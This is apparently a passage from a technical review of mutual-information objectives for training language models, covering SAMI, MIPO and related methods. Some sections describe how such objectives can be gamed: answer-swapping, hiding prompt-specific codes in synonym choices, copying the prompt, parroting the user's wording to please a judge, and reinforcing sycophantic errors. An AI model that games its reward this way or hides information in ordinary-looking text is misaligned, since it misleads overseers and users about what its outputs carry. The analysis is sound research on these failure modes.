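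Accuracy rises from 30% to 37.5%, even though the right and wrong solutions receive the same reward. All of the gain comes from "I don't know" becoming less likely, and the two solutions share that probability in their original ratio of 3 to 5. A smaller β would not help, because two responses with equal PMI keep the same ratio at any β. More generally, if a share g of the responses to a question are generic and the rest occur only for that question, accuracy at the optimum is about the original accuracy divided by 1 − g, so a model that never gives generic responses gains nothing.

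With four attempts, pass@k rises from 76% to 85%, but a majority vote over many attempts would pick the wrong solution both before and after training. A higher pass@k therefore does not prove that a reward can recognise correct answers.

Whether the new policy is better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If a correct solution earns one point, a wrong one loses one and "I don't know" earns zero, the expected score falls from −0.20 to −0.25. Admitting ignorance has a low PMI even when the model does it selectively. If the model said "I don't know" to only a tenth of the questions, and equally often to each of them, the PMI of that response would be log 10, or 2.3 nats. A confident mistake specific to one question would still have a PMI of 6.9 nats.

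These results assume that each solution belongs to a single question. If the wrong solution is instead a mistake that the model makes with the same probability on ten of the 1,000 questions, its ratio to the average falls from 1,000 to 100, and its weight falls from 500 to 50. The same could happen to the correct solution if ten questions had the same short answer.

| Policy at β = 1 | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
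|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Optimum when both solutions are unique | 0.375 | 0.625 | below 0.001 |
| Optimum when ten questions share the wrong solution | 0.857 | 0.143 | below 0.001 |
| Optimum when ten questions share the correct solution | 0.057 | 0.943 | below 0.001 |

The signal can therefore greatly raise accuracy if mistakes tend to be generic, for instance because the model ignores part of the question or formats its answer incorrectly. It can lower accuracy just as much if correct answers tend to be more generic than mistakes. The mathematics does not determine which pattern is more common, and this may differ between models and datasets.

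Multiple-choice questions behave differently if the response is a single letter, because the same letters are used for every question. If the model chooses each of four letters equally often overall, ref(y) is 1/4 for all of them, and the optimum at β = 1 is proportional to ref(y|x)², which sharpens the original distribution. Letters with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 end up at about 0.69, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.03. Accuracy on the question rises from 50% to 69% if the first letter is correct, but falls from 30% to 25% if the second is.

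In MIPO's actual training data, however, the rejected responses come only from other prompts. This removes the ceiling on the score, so two solutions that are unique to a question can score differently, depending on how improbable each would be as a response to some other question. A long solution full of names and numbers will tend to score higher than a short one, and a β of 0.1 raises any such advantage to the tenth power. Length and detail may correlate with correctness in some datasets, but the score includes no separate test of correctness.

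### Swapped answers and private codes

The scores discussed so far use the reference model's probabilities. A perfect maximiser has even more freedom when the score uses the policy's own probabilities, as in SAMI and some forms of online reinforcement learning.

Suppose a policy answers all 1,000 questions correctly, and all the answers differ. A second policy gives each question the answer to the next question on the list, and gives the last question the first answer. Both policies produce the same answers equally often, so H(Y) is the same. The question fully determines the answer under each policy, so H(Y|X) is zero for both. The mutual information is therefore 6.9 nats in each case, even though the second policy is always wrong.

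The same argument applies to any one-to-one relabelling of the responses. A policy could reach the maximum by answering each question with a unique serial number, a unique string of nonsense, or the question itself.

In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) showed the consequences of this freedom in image recognition. They used networks called encoders to turn the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits into two lists of numbers, and trained the encoders to raise an estimate of the mutual information between the lists. They then used a linear classifier to identify the digit from the top half's list. Given the top half's raw pixels instead, such a classifier was right about 85% of the time.

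Some of the encoders were invertible, meaning the original pixels can be recovered exactly from their output. Every invertible encoder therefore attains the maximum mutual information. Tschannen and colleagues nevertheless trained one that made the classifier significantly less accurate than it was on raw pixels. They point out that a compressed image file would probably have the same effect, because it preserves all the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot easily use.

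Training invertible encoders with InfoNCE improved the classifier, even though the true mutual information could not change. Tschannen and colleagues argue that the design of the networks and the estimator explains the improvement. When they compared critics, simpler ones clearly improved on raw pixels, while a flexible one barely did, even though it gave a tighter bound under one of their two estimators. They also trained a convolutional network, a design suited to images, and a plain network to the same estimated mutual information. The convolutional network gave clearly better representations, although both kinds reached about 94% accuracy when trained with labels.

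They conclude that maximising mutual information is "clearly not sufficient" for good representations. The experiments used small networks and one simple test of quality, so they do not predict how a language model will behave. But relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged whatever the model. In a language model, the pretrained network probably has the effect that encoder design had in these experiments, by making some high-information policies much easier to reach than others.

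Codes do appear when researchers train language models this way. In *UpSkill*, one Qwen model responded in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax for some of its strategy numbers, and a Llama model often began by repeating the problem when given one particular number. The differences between strategies were mostly in formatting or paraphrase. In some failed runs, the strategies became separate kinds of gibberish, which raised the score and destroyed accuracy. The paper's lemma linking mutual information to pass@k assumes that strategies with different outputs also differ in accuracy, but switching languages need not change accuracy.

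Skill discovery for simulated agents has the same weakness. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) notes that networks easily detect tiny numerical differences, so skills that look almost identical may still be perfectly distinguishable to a network. The 2018 method of Eysenbach and colleagues prevented one kind of code by identifying skills from the states an agent visits rather than from its actions, so an agent could not mark a skill with a movement that left its surroundings and its own position unchanged. Text does not allow this separation, because a model's tokens are both its actions and their visible result.

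### What a frozen model and a KL penalty can block

Scoring responses with a frozen reference model removes the reward for swapping answers. Under the reference model, the next question's answer is far less probable after this question than on average, so its PMI is strongly negative. A newly invented nonsense string is about equally improbable after every prompt, so its PMI is close to zero.

A model can still learn to copy the prompt when the score is frozen. The copy is much more probable after that prompt than after any other, so it scores near the maximum under any reasonable language model. The 2019 dialogue model learned to copy even though a fixed model computed its reward.

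The KL penalty contributes the factor ref(y|x) to MIPO's optimum, which keeps copying rare. Suppose the reference model in the 1,000-question example repeats the question with probability 0.001, taken from the share for "I don't know". The copy's weight is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, out of a total of about 801, so its probability rises only to 0.00125. Without the penalty, a policy that always copied the question would score as well as one that always solved it.

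A KL penalty also limits private codes when the policy's own probabilities define the score, but its weight matters. In the worst case, the reference model's responses do not depend on the prompt at all, and the policy can raise the mutual information only by inventing a code. The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, averaged over prompts, is then exactly

I(X;Y) + KL(π(y)‖ref(y)),

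where π(y) is the policy's average over prompts. The second term cannot be negative, so a code that conveys I nats costs at least βI. If β is 1 or more, no code is worth its cost. If β is smaller, a code can be profitable as long as the policy's average output still resembles ordinary text.

Such a code can look like ordinary text. A stock paragraph might have ten places where either of two synonyms would be equally natural. Choosing the synonyms according to the prompt allows 1,024 versions of the paragraph, enough to give each of 1,000 prompts its own. At β = 0.1, this code adds 6.9 nats of mutual information and incurs a penalty of only 0.7, but it doesn't make the paragraph any more helpful to readers.

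*UpSkill* uses a weaker penalty, which compares the base model with the average over strategies. It therefore discourages gibberish, which the base model would hardly ever produce, but lets strategies differ in wording if together they resemble the base model's usual output. This is partly deliberate, since the method needs the strategies to differ. In the experiments, a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 had often collapsed into repeating a word or phrase endlessly, and the penalty prevented this.

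Using both a frozen reference model and a KL penalty does not discourage the wrong solution in the 1,000-question example, because that solution is fluent, fits the question, and is already likely under the reference model.

### When dependence on the context is the goal

The score matches the goal much more closely when a good response depends on the context. Suppose that in the running example the first user is the 7th-grader and the second is the mathematician, and that A is an elementary explanation of random variables, B an advanced one and G a stock paragraph. MIPO's optimum makes the elementary explanation more probable and the advanced one less probable for the 7th-grader, and does the reverse for the mathematician. The frozen score now penalises the error of giving each user the other's explanation.

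This works only if the reference model is already more likely to give an explanation to the reader it suits than to other readers. If it gave the advanced explanation more often to the 7th-grader than to the mathematician, training would strengthen that mistake. Nam and colleagues add that the signal may be too weak to learn from when the prompts or contexts in the training data are very similar.

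For training to favor good responses, they must also differ between contexts. The year a treaty was signed is the same for everyone, so the correct year has a PMI near zero if the reference model gives it equally often to all users. If one user mistakenly says the year was 1920, and this makes the reference model more likely to answer "1920", that answer has a positive PMI, and training makes the sycophantic error more common.

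A response can also depend too much on its context. In an example from Nam and colleagues, a user asks for sensitivity to dietary restrictions, cultural tastes and health, and then asks why a speaker in a dialogue wants a salad. After training, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters listed dietary preferences, cultural tastes, health-related matters and social interaction as possible reasons. Three of these four headings closely follow the user's wording. The response clearly depends on the context, but that alone does not make it a better explanation of the dialogue. In personalisation, repeating the context is equivalent to copying the prompt, and a judge who checks only whether the response addresses the user's preferences may also reward it.

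### Preparing for a later reward

Training on a signal that does not distinguish good behaviour from bad might still prepare a policy to learn from a reward that does. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyses this possibility for agents that learn skills by maximising mutual information. In its setting, the agent moves among a finite number of states, and the reward introduced later depends only on the state. The paper describes each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with earlier steps counting more.

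The achievable shares form a many-sided solid called a polytope. For any reward, at least one corner is optimal, and every corner is optimal for some reward. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between each skill's shares and the average over all skills, so maximising it selects policies as far as possible from that average. These policies lie at corners, so every learned skill is optimal for some reward, though not necessarily one that anybody wants. For example, falling over, a skill the half cheetah learned, could be optimal for a reward that favours lying on the ground.

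The learned skills cover only a small part of what might be useful. Apart from special geometric coincidences, there are at most as many distinct skills as states. The number of corners, each a possible optimal policy, can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there could be about a million (4¹⁰) possible optimal policies but no more than ten skills. In one example with three states, the method found only two skills. Someone who picks the best of the learned skills will therefore often miss the best policy, and asking for more skills only produces duplicates.

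Suppose an agent starts with shares ρ, learns the reward r, and moves to new shares ρ*. Its total loss is its regret, meaning how far its reward falls short of the best achievable, plus KL(ρ*‖ρ), a penalty for changing the shares. An adversary chooses the reward that makes this loss as large as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the starting point with the smallest worst-case loss is the average over the skills that maximise mutual information. An agent can produce this average by picking a skill at random, with the learned probabilities, and following it.

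The proof uses the same mathematics as DPO. For a given reward, the best new shares are proportional to ρ(s) exp(r(s)), the form of the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1. Let ρ⁺ denote the shares of a policy that is optimal for the reward. Substituting the best new shares into the cost shows that the worst reward for the agent is log [ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)] plus a constant, which makes the total cost KL(ρ⁺‖ρ). The best starting point therefore minimises the largest divergence from any achievable policy. By a classical theorem of information theory, that point is the average that maximises mutual information.

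The guarantee assumes that the agent can move to the best new shares in one exact step, without exploring or working out how to change its network. The researchers call this model of learning "somewhat unrealistic and idealized". *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) notes that maximising mutual information encourages distinguishable skills but may not make them cover the range of possible states.

The theorem does not transfer directly to prompts and responses, because it assumes the algorithm can choose how often to use each skill, whereas a training set fixes how often each prompt appears. Its guarantee also covers every possible reward equally, including one that favours wrong answers. At most, the theorem supports training on mutual information before an external reward is available, and that reward would still be needed to select which behaviour to keep.

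## Experiments on following principles and user preferences

SAMI and MIPO are meant to make a response depend more on its context. Researchers have mostly tested them by asking another language model which responses suit the context better.

### SAMI on dialogue

Fränken and colleagues presented SAMI at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. They worked with base models, which have had pre-training but no instruction tuning. They measured success by win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge preferred the trained model's response to another model's. The judge, GPT-4, read the constitution and the two responses, which were shown in random order, and chose the response that followed the principles better. It could not declare a tie, so two equally good models would each win about half the time. Each win rate comes from 250 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points.

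The first experiment used Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and opening messages from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of both ordinary and harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus wrote a principle about being helpful, a principle about being harmless, and an opposite for each, which the researchers shortened by hand. Pairing one version of each principle gave four constitutions. Under one, the model should give detailed answers and offer constructive alternatives to harmful requests. Under another, it should answer every request in detail and disregard ethics and the law.

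After the third iteration, the trained model's win rate over the original Mistral-7B was 66% on ordinary requests and 77% on harmful ones. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same base model after standard instruction tuning, it was 54% and 57%. The 54% could easily be due to chance. But SAMI restarts from the base model at each iteration, so the final model was trained for only six gradient steps, on 768 examples. Such brief training probably brings out behaviour that the base model already had, which is also how Fränken and colleagues explain the result. The test favoured SAMI in one respect, because the judge applied a constitution that only the SAMI model had been trained on.

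In the published responses, when a user asked how to pick a lock, the base model listed tools and steps, while the trained model declined and suggested a locksmith. Other responses from the trained model repeat the constitution's wording. It introduced a pumpkin pie recipe as "detailed and insightful", a phrase the constitution uses to describe the answers it asks for, and refused to give out an actor's email address because doing so was not within "the scope of my constitution". A judge who compares responses with the constitution may reward this repetition, although it doesn't help the user.

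SAMI also made the responses longer, and GPT-4 tends to prefer long responses. To correct for this, the researchers computed one win rate for responses longer than the base model's and another for the rest, then averaged the two. The 66% and 77% figures include this correction. Without it, the win rates over the base model in later iterations were higher.

The loss used no preference labels, but the researchers still decided what counted as good behaviour. They discarded sampled responses that began with "I'm sorry" so that the model would not learn evasive refusals. They also chose the helpful and harmless constitution for the evaluation. The loss treats all four constitutions alike, so it also rewards the model for following the one that disregards the law. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that their method could train models to follow harmful principles.

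### Summaries, weak principle writers and a larger model

In the second experiment, models summarised Reddit posts under principles about being concise and comprehensive. To test whether SAMI needs a strong model to write the principles, Fränken and colleagues compared principles written by Claude 3 Opus with principles written by the much weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. The table gives win rates after three iterations.

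| Trained model | Writer of the principles | Against its own base model | Against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | Claude 3 Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 62% | 68% |

The choice of writer made almost no difference, at least for principles this simple. Trained Mistral-7B had overtaken its instruction-tuned version in dialogue, but it did not do so here. Trained Mixtral-8x7B beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, but it is a stronger model and was already slightly ahead before training.

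These win rates are not corrected for length, because the constitution asks for brevity. Part of the gain over the base models may also come from tidier output. In one published example, the original Mistral-7B repeated the same sentence until it ran out of space, whereas the trained model finished its summary normally, which a judge would prefer under almost any principle.

The third experiment used Llama 3 70B and a wider range of principles. Claude 3 Opus wrote twenty principles for summaries, such as writing like a pirate, using emojis or being sceptical, each with an opposite. Each constitution combined two principles. The researchers trained on fifteen of the principles and kept the other five for testing. They doubled the number of gradient steps to 4, 8 and 12 because they expected the variety to prevent overfitting.

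The trained model's win rate over its base model was 60% on the fifteen training principles and 63% on five new ones. These rose to 68% and 67% when the model first reasoned about how to apply the principles. Training therefore also helped the model follow written style instructions that were not in the training set, though the new principles were not very different from the old. They included satire and sarcasm, while the training set included humour and scepticism. Fränken and colleagues compared the 70B model only with its base version, so the experiment does not show how SAMI compares with instruction tuning at that size.

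### The reported bounds and the log N ceiling

Fränken and colleagues also measured the lower bound on I(Y;C|X) that SAMI raises. In the dialogue experiment, the bound started at 1.27 for ordinary requests and 1.91 for harmful ones, and rose with training.

The second value, 1.91, is too high for the published formula if the unit is nats. With K constitutions, the bound cannot exceed log K, even when the model writes its responses at temperature 0. SAMI trains with two constitutions per prompt, so the limit is 0.69 nats. With the four dialogue constitutions, the limit rises to 1.39 nats, which is above 1.27 but still below 1.91.

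Both values would be possible in bits, since four constitutions allow up to 2 bits, but the published loss code uses natural logarithms, and starting at 1.91 out of 2 bits would leave little room for improvement. The values might instead be sums of several terms. Whatever the explanation, the rise over training is more informative than the absolute values.

On summaries, the starting bounds were far lower, at 0.10 for Mistral-7B and 0.19 for Mixtral-8x7B with the weaker writer's principles. Training still produced win rates of 71% and 63% over the base models, similar to those in dialogue. SAMI needs some initial link between principles and responses, but a weak one was enough in these experiments.

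### What happens when the judge cannot see the principles

*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024) tests SAMI on a broader mix of tasks. Govande was at Stanford, like Fränken's group, and thanks Fränken for making the work possible, so the paper is a follow-up rather than an independent replication.

Govande planned to train the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on its own responses, as in the original method, but they gave too weak a signal. He therefore had the instruction-tuned version write the responses and trained the base model on those. The experiment therefore partly tests learning from a better model. The data covered 19,663 prompts from eight datasets, each with a constitution of two principles. For mathematics, one principle was either to think step by step or to give only a concise final answer.

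The base model first learned to imitate the good examples through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Govande then trained one copy of the SFT model with a single iteration of SAMI and another with DPO, and compared all three models on MT-Bench, a benchmark of varied user requests. GPT-4 judged how well the responses followed the principles. SAMI won 58% of comparisons with the SFT model and 57.5% with DPO, while DPO won 56.5% against the SFT model. SAMI's advantage over SFT was greatest in mathematics and role-play, and smallest in coding and STEM questions.

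GPT-4 then compared the same models using the benchmark's standard instructions, without any principles. Every win rate fell to between 49% and 51%. Govande had expected this, since the training pairs only strengthen a model's response to instructions in either direction. In this experiment, the signal made the model easier to steer but didn't make its answers better in general, so someone still has to supply a worthwhile instruction.

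SAMI can also be slow because it scores every response under every constitution. *ENIGMA* (2025), which adds a similar loss to GRPO, reports that computing the full matrix of scores for each question made a training step take about ten times as long as with GRPO alone. Drawing the mismatched pairs from the rest of the batch reduced the step time to between 1.0 and 1.2 times that of GRPO alone. MIPO doesn't need this matrix because it generates its pairs beforehand and trains on them with ordinary DPO.

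### MIPO on the preferences of users

In *Maximizing mutual information between user-contexts and responses improves LLM personalization*, the first version of the MIPO paper, Nam, Li and Jaques (2026) started from five instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. They ran each training method with three random seeds, except on the 7B model, which had one run.

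In two of the three datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM, real people talked to language models and picked the response they preferred. Community Alignment has 3,000 participants from many countries, and PRISM has 1,500 from 75 countries. The third, Multifaceted Bench, contains 921 instructions with synthetic descriptions of what a user wants in style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. The researchers split each description into its four parts, so the same instruction appears with four different preferences.

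The main baseline is personalised prompting, in which the untrained model receives the user's preferences and an instruction to follow them. SFT trains the model on its own personalised responses, without rejected ones. Nam and colleagues also adapted SAMI's loss to this task, using two contexts per prompt and only the term that compares contexts for a given response.

A judge scored each response from 1 to 5 on how well it met each preference. A response counted as a win if its total score equalled or exceeded that of a comparison response, which was the one the user had chosen in the two datasets with real users and one by GPT-4o in Multifaceted Bench. Qwen2.5 14B judged the Qwen models and Llama 3 8B judged the Llama models, so scores from the two families are not comparable. The table averages the published win rates (in per cent) over the three datasets.

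| Model | No context | Prompting | SFT | SAMI's loss | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 42.4 | 76.6 | 77.5 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3B | 51.7 | 79.4 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.4 | 47.3 | 45.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 30.8 | 62.9 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 71.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 35.7 | 69.0 | 69.6 | 71.1 | 71.4 |

Telling the model about the user accounts for most of the improvement over giving it no context. MIPO adds another 9 to 23 points in the four smaller models and about 2 points in the largest. SAMI's loss also beats prompting on average in all five models, which is useful evidence for SAMI because it comes from another group. But its results were less consistent, and on Community Alignment it did worse than prompting for the two smaller Qwen models. Two of the three scores behind SAMI's average for Llama 3B exactly match another baseline's, including the standard deviations,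 so they may be copying errors.

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Nam and colleagues report relative gains over prompting of 3% to 16%, and of 51% for Qwen 1.5B. The 51% corresponds to a rise in the average score from about 47 to 71 points. An average of 71 is consistent with the PRISM score of 60.3 listed for that model in a comparison of different negatives. The main results in the paper's first version give 56.5, which lowers the average to 70 and the relative gain to 48%, still a large gain. The comparison of negatives lists the same two PRISM scores, 60.31 and 59.79, for Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 3B, so one pair may be another copying error.

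MIPO's gain at 7B is too small to rely on. The test sets appear to have contained 200, 194 and 84 items, judging by the fractions in the published percentages. If so, the improvements of 3, 0.5 and 3.6 points amount to six, one and three more wins, from a single training run. Online training with an AI judge as the reward scored higher than MIPO at 7B.

### Which negatives help

On the four smaller models, Nam and colleagues compared their three kinds of negatives: reshuffled responses from other training examples, responses to the same prompt for a random user, and responses to the prompt with no user information. The table again shows averages over the three datasets and repeats the SFT scores for comparison.

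| Model | SFT | Reshuffled | Random context | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 77.5 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3B | 84.4 | 86.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 45.1 | 54.5 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.1 | 66.1 | 70.4 | 71.4 |

The contrast makes reshuffling score 2 to 9 points higher than SFT on the same text. Random and missing contexts, which do not let the policy succeed by recognising the topic, score even higher on average in every model.

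The difference is clearest for Qwen 1.5B on Multifaceted Bench, where prompting scored 39%, reshuffled negatives 41%, random contexts 56% and missing contexts 75%. Without user information, this model's win rate was only 15%, so the rejected responses in the missing-context pairs were usually much less personalised than the chosen ones. A response written for another user still reflects some preference.

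Most of MIPO's scores in the main results match those obtained with missing contexts as the source of negatives. The scores for Llama 3B on Multifaceted Bench and Qwen 3B on Community Alignment instead match those for random contexts, which were higher by half a point or less. Choosing the source of negatives after seeing the scores would inflate a method's results, but it could have made little difference here because missing contexts alone come within 2 points of the best score for every model and dataset.

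With random contexts on Multifaceted Bench, the average over the four models was 77.8% with one negative, 78.6% with three, 81.3% with five and 80.8% with ten. More negatives also mean more training pairs, which could explain some of the improvement. Ten random contexts should approximate the average over users much better than a single missing-context response, but for Qwen 1.5B they reached only 58%, against 75% with missing contexts. Missing contexts must therefore do something besides approximating that average, probably teaching the model to stop falling back on its default answer.

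In a control experiment, the four models were trained using DPO, with random letters and digits of the same length as the chosen responses serving as the rejected ones. They scored 79.8%, 90.5%, 34.5% and 64.3%, compared with 79.0%, 90.5%, 39.7% and 64.3% for SFT on the same dataset. When the rejected responses contained no information about the user, DPO did no better overall than imitating the chosen responses. This is good evidence that the gains come from the contrast between contexts and not from DPO itself.

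### Diversity of the output

Training on a model's own output can make its responses more alike. Nam and colleagues checked for this with self-BLEU, which measures how much a set of responses overlaps in short word sequences, so a lower score means more variety. MIPO lowered the average score across datasets for all five models, from 0.310 to 0.256 for Qwen 1.5B but only from 0.310 to 0.309 for Qwen 7B. Of the 15 model-dataset pairs, MIPO increased variety in 11, while SFT reduced it in 11.

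Nam and colleagues attribute the result to the −log p(y) term in the objective, which penalises responses that are common across prompts. If so, self-BLEU is measuring differences between prompts or users. The data support this reading, since the largest drops were on Multifaceted Bench, where each instruction appears with four preferences, so responses to different users were becoming less alike. This is welcome because many people worry that language models give everyone the same answer. But the result doesn't show that one user who asks the same question several times would get more varied answers, and raising mutual information tends to reduce that kind of variety.

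### Ties, judges and the source of the contexts

Counting ties as wins makes the scores hard to interpret. If 30% of comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, a model that is no better than its opponent gets a win rate of 65%. If the judge gave every response the same mark, the win rate would be 100%. The rule applies equally to MIPO and the baselines, so it doesn't automatically favour MIPO, but a method can raise its score just by turning losses into ties.

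The same problem affects the evidence that the judges are reliable. Nam and colleagues report that their judges agreed with people's actual choices more than 90% of the time, again counting ties as agreement. They also give stricter figures, which make it possible to separate the ties:

| Judge and dataset | Chosen response scored higher | Tie | Rejected response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
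| Llama 3 8B, Community Alignment | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B, PRISM | 68.5% | 23.5% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Community Alignment | 63% | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, PRISM | 78% | 13.5% | 8.5% |

An agreement rate that counts ties as agreement can be meaningless. Qwen2.5 3B reached 100% agreement by this measure on Community Alignment, but it scored the chosen response higher only 6% of the time, because it gave nearly every response a 5. The two judges in the main evaluation are much better. When they scored two responses differently, they gave the user's choice the higher score about nine times in ten.

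That accuracy is surprisingly high, since Nam and colleagues note that the best reward models predict people's choices only 60% to 62% of the time when given a person's stated preferences or past conversations. How the researchers made the contexts may explain the gap. Participants in the two real-user datasets picked responses but did not say why, so the researchers gave GPT-4o the options and each person's choice and had it write general instructions that would explain the choice. The contexts therefore contain information from human preference labels. If the judges had to predict some of the same choices, they had a considerable advantage.

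This also qualifies the claim that MIPO needs no additional data. Computing the reward requires no labels, but human choices shaped the inputs on Community Alignment and PRISM. Nam and colleagues reply that every baseline received the same contexts, so the comparison measures only how well a model uses them, which is a fair defence of the ranking in the table. They add that real datasets rarely include preferences in people's own words unless the researchers ran a survey, which they consider a serious limitation of personalisation research. Multifaceted Bench avoids preference labels, and MIPO beat prompting on it by 11 to 35 points in the smaller models. But the benchmark's preferences are synthetic, and GPT-4o rewrote them as things a user might say.

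The judging instructions also closely match the training signal. The judge must give a 1 "if the response is general" and a 5 if it meets the user's preference. Mutual information training penalises general responses, so some improvement on this scale is almost guaranteed if the training works at all. Neither the reward nor the judging instructions cover accuracy. In the four examples that Nam and colleagues publish, the trained model's answer is longer than the original model's. A longer answer has more room to touch on a preference, so length could account for part of the gain.

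No independent group appears to have repeated MIPO's personalisation tests. A useful replication would use preferences that users wrote themselves, have those users judge the responses, and score accuracy separately.

### Later work on learning about users

MIPO assumes that a description of the user is available. Researchers have since looked for ways to learn what users want without a written description or many labelled responses.

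*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as the source of information. Its method, SDPO, updates the model based on how the user responds to previous outputs.

In one test, Qwen3 8B went through 1,500 interactions in which three compatible preferences appeared one after another, and it learned the later ones without losing the earlier ones. Language models played the users and judged the results, so it is still unclear how well the method works with real people, who often leave without saying what was wrong.

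*UPSHIFT* (2026) also uses corrections and requests for revision in past conversations, but it does no training. It derives a direction in the model's internal activations from how a user's conversations develop over time, then adds that direction whenever the model answers the same user. The prompt doesn't need a description of the user.

*Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) uses online reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 4B to write user profiles. The reward comes from rankings that a frozen judge makes in two directions, with a penalty for length. One baseline changes only the reward, basing it on performance on the final task, to separate the effect of the self-supervised reward from that of reinforcement learning.

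Other methods still use some human labels. *PerSPL* (2026) starts with a few comparisons from each user and a large pool of unlabelled responses that all users share. It estimates which of these responses each user would like and keeps only the confident estimates as extra training data. The same response can therefore count as good for one user and bad for another. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) raises the mutual information between responses and a vector of preferences. Only one of the two terms in its loss needs preference feedback.

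*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) describes "personalisation divergence", in which DPO's training objective improves while the personalised text gets worse. The risk is greater when the pairs come from comparisons between users or from an automatic process, because superficial features of style can then dominate the loss. MIPO generates its pairs automatically, and its random-context pairs also compare users. Its training loss is therefore a poor guide to whether personalisation is improving, and a small set of preference labels from real users would be a useful check.

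## Experiments on mathematics and multiple-choice questions

Mathematics and multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, but since mutual information includes no test of correctness, any gain in accuracy needs an explanation.

### Choosing prompts by mutual information

Some early evidence that mutual information tracks accuracy came from work without training. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) wanted to choose good prompt templates, the fixed wording that surrounds each question. They prepared 20 templates for each of eight datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each template, they ran 500 inputs through a model and recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer. They estimated H(Y) − H(Y|X) by averaging the 500 distributions, taking the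 entropy of that average, and subtracting the average entropy of the individual distributions. A template that leads the model to answer "yes" to almost everything therefore scores close to zero.

With the largest model, GPT-3 175B, the template with the highest mutual information was more accurate than the average template on all eight datasets, and it was the best of the 20 on three. On average, choosing this template achieved 90% of the possible improvement over the average template. The method was less reliable with smaller models. It also did poorly on two datasets where almost no combination of model and template did better than guessing.

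Sorensen and colleagues expected the method to work because GPT-3 seemed well calibrated, so its confident answers should usually be right. The method also had few ways to go wrong. A template that made the model swap "yes" and "no" would score as well as a perfect one, but people rarely write such templates. The model's weights were fixed, so it could not learn a code. Training gives a policy much more freedom than choosing among 20 sensible templates does.

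### MIPO's results

Nam and colleagues tested MIPO on four sets of school-level questions, using the same five instruction-tuned models as in their main personalisation tests. Two of the sets, GSM8K and SVAMP, consist of arithmetic word problems. The other two, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, consist of multiple-choice science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The mathematics prompts included eight worked examples and an instruction to write the final number after four hash signs. The ARC prompts had no examples.

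For GSM8K, the researchers trained on 5,000 problems and tested on 200. For SVAMP, they trained on 700 SVAMP problems and 700 GSM8K problems, then tested on another 300 from SVAMP. They tested on 500 questions from each part of ARC. The rejected response in each training pair was the model's response to a different question.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four tests. As before, SFT trained each model on its own responses. The last column gives results for online training with PPO, in which a response received a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matched the known answer and 0 otherwise.

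| Model | Before training | SFT | MIPO | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 37.7 | 35.5 | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3B | 74.7 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 72.6 | 66.9 | 75.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 86.6 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 91.7 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 90.4 |

MIPO raised average accuracy for every model, by 7.5 points for Llama 1B but only half a point for Qwen 7B. The "20%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative gain for Llama 1B. Accuracy rose in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and test, stayed the same in one, and fell by at most 1.2 points in five. On ARC-Challenge, it rose for all five models.

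Most of these gains are small compared with the uncertainty. With 200 problems and an accuracy of 70%, one standard error is about 3 points. For the average over the four tests, it is roughly 0.7 to 1.3 points, depending on the model. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this error, but repeating the training with three random seeds does not, because every run answers the same questions. The gain for Llama 1B is clearly larger than the noise, and the gain for Qwen 1.5B probably is too. Each of the other three could be due to chance, although it is mildly encouraging that all of them are positive. On Qwen 7B, which had only one training run, MIPO gained 11 correct answers on ARC-Challenge and one on SVAMP, and lost one on GSM8K.

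### What the comparison with fine-tuning isolates

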